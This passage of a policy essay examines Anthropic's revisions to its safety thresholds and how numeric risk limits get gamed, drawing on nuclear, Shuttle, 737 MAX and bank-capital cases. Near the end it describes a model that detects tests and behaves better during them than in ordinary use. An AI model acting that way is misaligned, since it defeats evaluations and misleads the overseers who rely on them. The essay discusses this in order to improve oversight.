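Anthropic may have made these changes because it learned from experience that its early rules were badly designed, or it may have relaxed each rule because the rule was about to become burdensome. Both explanations could apply to the same revision.

There is a fairly strong case that Anthropic was learning when it revised the automated-research threshold. Four months after narrowing the definition, the company announced that it had met the threshold. It based the announcement on expectations, even though it could have pointed to a current model that fell short. A company that had narrowed the definition to avoid ever meeting it would be unlikely to do that. Anthropic also added requirements in other revisions. It created the automated-research threshold in 2024 and a threshold for helping state weapons programmes in 2025. In April 2026, it gave the trustees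 the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers.

There is stronger evidence that Anthropic changed the consequences of reaching its research threshold than that it changed the definitions. Until the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and crossing the threshold required a written explanation of how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models. By November, meeting the threshold no longer required a pause except in the two situations involving competitors. The announcement therefore placed less of a burden on Anthropic than it would have a year earlier, which makes it weaker evidence of good faith. Anthropic made this change openly and defended it by pointing to its rivals' behaviour, so it was a deliberate choice about what to promise rather than a discovery that models were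 less dangerous.

The timing of some of the changes, especially those in May 2025, is suspicious, but it does not show whether they were honest corrections. A company usually studies a rule most closely just before it has to apply it, so honest corrections would also cluster then. The direction of the changes does not show this either. If the company deliberately made its first thresholds strict because it knew so little, better knowledge would tend to loosen them.

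Applying the old and new wording to the same model would give better evidence. Whenever Anthropic revises a threshold or safeguard standard, it could state whether any existing or planned model would have failed the old version but passes the new one. If the answer is usually no, the revisions have generally not helped particular models pass. If models often pass only because of a revision, each revision needs a much better justification, ideally from someone outside the company. For May 2025, Anthropic would state whether the security that protected Opus 4 met the standard that applied before May 14.

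Dated internal records would also help, because they could show whether staff proposed a change before or after they saw the test results that made the old rule burdensome. An embedded evaluator could confirm the dates without publishing anything confidential. Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the trustees, so nobody outside the company's governance is required to ask for such records.

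Amodei says that Anthropic will extend the pretraining delay if security and alignment have not improved enough by January. Outsiders will be able to check that decision against a rule written in advance only if the company publishes its standard before deciding. Otherwise, they will have to take its word that the models met the standard.

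## Whether numeric limits improve decisions or get gamed

If Anthropic publishes a numeric limit on risk before its January decision, it will have a reason to produce an estimate just below that limit. AI companies have hardly any experience with such limits, but nuclear operators, banks, NASA and aircraft makers have a lot, and we can compare many of their estimates with the accidents and losses that followed.

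### What risk studies found in nuclear plants

Until the 1970s, US regulators judged reactors by design rules. Designers listed the accidents they thought credible, such as the rupture of a large cooling pipe, and showed that the plant could survive each one. In an early attempt to add probabilities in the mid-1960s, a contractor put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million billion per year. The lower figure implies that a reactor would have one major accident in about 700,000 times the age of the universe. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) reports that officials recognised the numbers were impossibly optimistic and blamed the difficulty of estimating failures with a common cause, such as two pumps that break because someone maintained both incorrectly.

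The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also known as WASH-1400, was the first full attempt. Norman Rasmussen of MIT and more than 50 contractors and officials spent three years tracing possible accidents through two US plants. They used fault trees, diagrams of the component failures that must combine to cause a larger failure. They found that small coolant leaks mattered much more than people had thought, and that the large pipe ruptures at the centre of the design rules mattered less. They also drew attention to the danger of a plant losing all its electrical power.

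In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, causing a small leak. The control panel misled the operators, who turned off pumps that the reactor needed, and the core partially melted. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study had examined a different make of reactor and had not listed this exact sequence, but it had identified small leaks and operator error as major causes of meltdowns. It had also identified loss of power as a risk, yet the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988, which shows that an estimate can reveal a weak point long before anyone has to fix it.

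The study's overall probabilities were much less successful. Its summary compared reactor accidents with natural disasters and other rare events but gave little idea of how uncertain the figures were. In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found that the study had badly understated its uncertainty. The group objected to optimistic assumptions about evacuation and to the treatment of fires, earthquakes and human error. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the agency's historian, quotes the group's complaint about the summary's "soothing tones". In January 1979, two months before Three Mile Island, the commissioners withdrew their endorsement of the summary, although NRC (1979) still supported wider use of risk assessment in its decisions.

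The historian argues that the method later succeeded because people stopped using it to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies, and engineers could use it to make reactors safer. From 1988, the NRC asked every US plant to use it to look for its own weak points. The NRC's *Individual plant examination program* covers 75 of the resulting studies, for 108 reactors. Nearly all the operators found something to improve, and the NRC's reviewers thought that many of these changes to equipment and procedures might not have happened otherwise.

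### Predicted and observed meltdowns

WASH-1400 put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Since then, the world's power reactors have had eight accidents with core damage in just over 15,000 reactor-years, or about 1 in 1,900. If the true rate had been 1 in 20,000, the chance of eight or more would have been about 1 in 800,000. In *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, Raju (2016) compared the industry's estimates with the record more carefully and concluded that the record rules them out with very high confidence, under any reasonable assumption about how safety standards have varied over time and between regions.

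Part of the gap comes from comparing different things. The accidents were not all independent, because a single tsunami caused three meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011. If only six of the eight accidents were independent, the chance rises to about 1 in 8,000, which is still tiny. WASH-1400 also studied two American plants and mainly considered faults inside them, while the record covers many designs and includes accidents caused by natural disasters. But tsunamis also endanger people living near a reactor, so an estimate that leaves out tsunamis is too low for setting a limit.

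Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), at the NRC, explain that regulators still need risk models, even with real accidents to learn from, because a model describes how a particular plant could fail and a count of past accidents at other plants does not. This is a good reason to use models to find weak points, but it does little to support very low estimates of total risk. WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, cites designers' estimates of one core-damage accident in 1.6 million reactor-years for one modern reactor and one in two million for another in *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*. These may be correct, but the industry's earlier estimates were too low by a factor of about ten, and there will not be enough operating experience to check the new ones for a very long time.

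### The Space Shuttle and the 737 MAX

NASA's estimates for the Space Shuttle were further off. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of *Challenger*, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance of losing at least two would have been about 1 in a million if the managers had been right, and 39% if the risk had been the engineers' 1 in 100.

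Feynman also described how each side had reached its number. A range safety officer found that about 1 in 25 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, and thought special care might reduce the rate to 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets were unmanned, and that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was necessarily close to 1. They were reporting how reliable a crewed vehicle should be as if it were the Shuttle's actual reliability.

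Boeing underestimated the severity of a software failure on the 737 MAX. The aircraft's MCAS software could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two categories below "catastrophic". US guidance allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight-hours, 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. The classification assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The House transportation committee found in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing later allowed the software to move the tail about four times as far but kept the classification. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

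After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. Despite this realistic estimate, the FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came a few months later.

### Banks that set their own capital

Banks provide the best evidence on gaming, because they make thousands of estimates and soon find out which were wrong. Regulators require them to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, or capital, which absorbs losses. The 1988 rules fixed the requirement for each broad type of loan. From 2007, large banks could use their own risk models instead. The lower the model's estimate of a borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, the less capital the bank needed.

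*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied the change in Germany, where 45 of 1,603 banks adopted the models. Supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans whose estimated risk determined its capital requirement and others whose estimated risk did not. Among banks lending to the same firm in the same year, those that stood to gain from a low estimate of the firm's chance of default gave estimates 22% to 29% lower than those that did not.

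Comparing the estimates with actual defaults gives an even larger gap. If regulators had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. In an earlier version of the paper, Behn and colleagues found that the models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

The banks probably knew that their estimates understated risk, since they charged higher interest on the loans that their models described as safer. They also under-reported risk most when they had the most to gain, for example when they were short of capital. The errors were mainly in estimates for new loans. Estimates for existing loans did not suddenly fall when the new rules began to apply to them, which supervisors would have noticed.

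Behn and colleagues think part of the gap may also have a more innocent explanation. If several banks assess the same borrower, the bank with the most optimistic model can offer the best terms and win the business. That bank then accumulates loans whose risk it has underestimated, even if nobody cheated. An AI company could make the same mistake by asking several consultants for a risk estimate and hiring the one whose method gave the lowest.

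Banks also used their own models to set the capital they held against trading losses. Each bank reported a daily loss that it expected to exceed on only 1 trading day in 100, or about 0.63 days per quarter. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly reports from large banks in the US, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. Losses exceeded the reported figure on an average of 0.54 days per quarter, which is consistent with honest reporting, but the average was 0.09 before the financial crisis and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009.

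The crisis surprised everyone, so a run of days when a bank's trading losses exceeded its reported risk level does not prove that the bank cheated. Begley and colleagues therefore compared banks within the same quarter and allowed for lasting differences between them. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more of these days in the next quarter, an increase of more than twice the average number. The effect was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most needed reliable reports.

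This is strong evidence against letting companies set their own requirements with their own models. It is weaker evidence against numeric limits in general, because the older fixed requirements were also numeric. Behn and colleagues favour simpler rules that give banks less discretion. But banks could game the simple rules too, by choosing the riskiest loans within a category, which earned more interest but required no more capital than the safest ones. Similarly, an AI rule that required the same safeguards for every model above a capability threshold would give developers no reason to add safeguards for the most dangerous ones.

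### How companies pass without being safer

The most common way to game a numeric limit is to choose favourable assumptions. Banks normally report more risk after markets have been volatile, but Begley and colleagues found that this link weakened when banks were short of capital, which suggests that they picked more convenient figures for volatility. A reviewer can compare the reported estimate with a number the same company uses when its own money is at stake, such as the interest rate a bank charges on a loan. For an AI developer, this might be what it tells its insurers. Another sign of gaming is that estimates are lower where a low answer benefits the company than where it makes no difference.

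A company can also meet a limit by splitting one risk into several smaller ones. The NRC asked plants to look for "vulnerabilities" without defining the word, and a common benchmark was a core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for the whole plant. NRC's *Individual Plant Examination Program* reports that some operators, including the owner of Oyster Creek, applied this figure to each accident sequence separately. By that method, a plant with 20 sequences at 1 in 20,000 each would pass, although its total would be 1 in 1,000, ten times the benchmark. A report that compares each part with the limit but never gives the total is a sign of this practice.

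Stopping the analysis once the estimate meets the limit is harder to detect, because every step may be correct. Suppose the first estimate is twice the limit. The analysts look for mistakes, find one whose correction halves the estimate, and stop. Another mistake, whose correction would have doubled it, stays in the calculation. Boeing's classification of a failure as "major" had a similar effect, because a major failure needs less analysis than a catastrophic one. A reviewer should ask for every draft of the estimate. If nearly all the corrections lower it and they end as soon as it meets the limit, someone needs to keep looking for mistakes.

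Where a rule has a sharp cut-off, companies may steer their results just under it. Bank supervisors put a bank in the "green" zone if its losses exceeded its reported risk estimate on no more than four days in a year. Five to nine such days put it in the "yellow" zone, which brought closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. Begley and colleagues found that banks just past the line had almost five times as many such days in the following quarter as those just below it. The two groups probably did not differ much in skill. Banks past the line had already incurred much of the penalty for crossing it, so they had less to lose from further under-reporting.

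If companies are steering test results to avoid a trigger, many scores will fall just below it and few just above. Suppose 40 scores fall within three points of a trigger and 30 of them are below it. If scores were equally likely to fall on either side, 30 or more would be below only about once in 900 times. A single AI company has too few models for this check, but a regulator could apply it across the industry.

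Finally, a company can redefine what it measures. In *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, Mosk, Ongena and colleagues studied European banks that had to raise their capital ratios in 2011. The banks substantially raised the official figure by changing accounting adjustments, without a matching increase in shareholders' money or any reduction in risk. American nuclear operators were similarly free to define what counted as a vulnerability. Some used limits for core damage and large releases that were 5 and 50 times looser, respectively, than the usual benchmarks. Others did not count a weakness if similar plants had it too, which resembles measuring an AI model's risk against its rivals. *Perspectives on plant vulnerabilities & other plant and containment improvements* (1996) found that only 20% of plants reported any vulnerabilities, though most proposed improvements.

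Even an agreed measure can leave out part of the danger. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2019) objects that the plants' studies cover the reactor core but omit the spent fuel stored beside it. When a result improves after a definition changes, a reviewer should recalculate it using the old definition. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some AI companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily distinguish this from honest revision unless the company kept a log of changes. Anthropic keeps such a log, which is why outsiders can criticize its redrafted thresholds.

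Capability thresholds and standards in words have most of the same weaknesses:

| Method | With a capability threshold | With a standard in words |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable assumptions | Testers give the model too little time or poor tools | Executives decide that a large increase is not "significant" |
| Splitting | Separate tests of planning and laboratory help each fall below their triggers | An argument rates many separate dangers as "low" and never combines them |
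| Stopping early | Testers stop looking for better prompts once a score is below the trigger | Reviewers stop once they agree on "low" |
| Steering under a cut-off | Engineers adjust the model until it scores 29% against a trigger of 30% | Less likely, since there is no exact line |
| Redefining | The company rewrites the ability or the test | The company changes what a word means without announcing it |

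Numbers make one of these methods easier by giving people an exact target, but they make the other four much easier to detect. Because German banks had stated probabilities, researchers could show that the banks needed 76% more capital. If the banks had only rated their borrowers' risk as "low", nobody could have calculated the shortfall.

### When AI tests stop measuring

The clearest evidence of selective testing in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking that companies want to top. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models there before it released Llama 4. A company that publishes only its best result will usually overstate its model's ability, because some versions score well by luck.

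In a safety test, a company benefits from a low score. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's true planning score is 33% and the trigger is 30%. In a single trial with 100 people, the model has about a 23% chance of scoring below the trigger. If the company runs five trials and reports only the lowest score, the chance rises to about 73%. A reviewer should therefore ask for a complete log of test runs, including abandoned ones. A low score can also result from careless work, as in Anthropic's first year of testing.

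Tests can also become saturated, meaning that models get nearly every question right. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of research ability. Anthropic then relied mainly on the survey of its own staff that METR later criticised. When a test is saturated, the decision can come to depend on opinion even though the written policy still has a numeric trigger. Reviewers can detect saturation by checking whether the last few models all scored close to the maximum.

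If a model can detect a test and behaves better in it than in ordinary use, every risk estimate based on that test will be too low, even if the developer is honest. Volkswagen deliberately created this problem in its diesel cars, using software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust during normal driving. The equivalent check for AI is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with samples of its real use. The problem is as serious for verbal ratings as for numbers, since both depend on the same tests.

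### Remedies and how well they have worked

Independent estimators have the longest record, and it is mixed. The Lewis group found serious faults in WASH-1400, but only three years after publication. German supervisors approved every bank's model in advance and still missed a very large shortfall. The FAA had delegated much of its certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing employees. Independence seems to help most when the outsider produces a separate number. Behn and colleagues found that banks under-reported risk less for the few German firms with an outside agency's credit rating, perhaps because a supervisor could easily compare that rating with the bank's estimate.

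This is another reason for an AI company to get a separate estimate from a panel that has not seen the company's own. Companies could also do much more internally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave seven of the twelve companies a zero for involving internal auditors.

Fixing methods in advance stops crude manipulation. German banks had to use a model internally for at least three years before supervisors would approve it. Once it was approved, they could not change it without permission or move individual loans in or out of it. But loan officers still supplied some of the inputs, including judgements about a firm's managers, and they could leave out bad news. A rule for AI should therefore fix the inputs that require judgement as well as the formula.

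Behn and colleagues doubt that the mismatch between capital and losses arose because strict rules made it hard for banks to update faulty models. The mismatch was worse under the version of the rules that gave banks more freedom. However, AI tests go out of date much faster than loan models. A reasonable compromise would be to fix the method for each AI model before testing starts and apply any improvements only to the next model.

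After Fukushima, Japan's regulator required nuclear operators to carry out a risk assessment every five years and publish it. This allowed Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues to compare the core-damage frequencies of Japanese reactors with those of American reactors of the same generation. An operator with an unusually low figure would probably be questioned about it. Publishing a range is better than publishing one number, but the range can still be too narrow, as the Lewis review showed. AI companies would have to leave out details that could help an attacker, but they could still publish the range and the assumption that affects it most.

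Scoring past estimates would show whether the ranges are too narrow. Bank supervisors do this by counting the days on which losses exceed the reported figure. Even with 250 trading days a year, the count is only a rough guide. A bank whose true rate of such days is exactly 1 in 100 has about an 11% chance of leaving the green zone, and a bank with twice that rate has about a 44% chance of staying in it. Scoring the final estimate is not feasible for a catastrophe with a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year, because supporting that number would take about 30,000 years without an attack.

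An AI company can instead check the accuracy of the inputs to its risk estimate. Before each red-teaming exercise, its analysts could give a 90% range for how many hours people will need to get past the filters. Over 20 exercises, about 18 results should fall inside their ranges. If only 12 do, the analysts are badly overconfident, and a regulator could require them to widen their other ranges too. This is probably the most neglected remedy in AI, and it doesn't require agreement on what risk is acceptable.

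Penalties for under-reporting risk have to be larger than the gain from it. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) describes a bank's choice between lower capital requirements now and possible penalties later. Under the trading rules, a bank held capital equal to three times its reported risk, and too many days with losses above the reported level could raise the multiplier to four at most. Even at that maximum, a bank that reported only 60% of its true risk would hold 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 times its true risk, compared with 3 times for an honest bank. By this formula, under-reporting by more than a quarter saved capital even after the bank was caught, although closer scrutiny might have hurt the bank in other ways.

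The penalty also has to account for the chance that a violation goes undetected. If a regulator detects one case in five, the fine must be more than five times what the company gained. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would then deter only companies that expected to gain less than $200,000, far less than a leading AI company could earn by releasing a model a few weeks early. A regulator could increase the penalty with the size of the error and keep it low for companies that report their own mistakes. Without that leniency, staff who find that an estimate was too low would have a good reason to keep quiet.

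Delayed penalties are a further difficulty. Begley and colleagues point out that a bank under-reports risk when capital is most expensive and pays the penalty later, when capital may be cheaper. An AI company in a close race would face the same temptation, since a fine next year may seem minor compared with staying ahead now. A regulator that could hold up a release while someone checked the estimate would remove most of the advantage of under-reporting.
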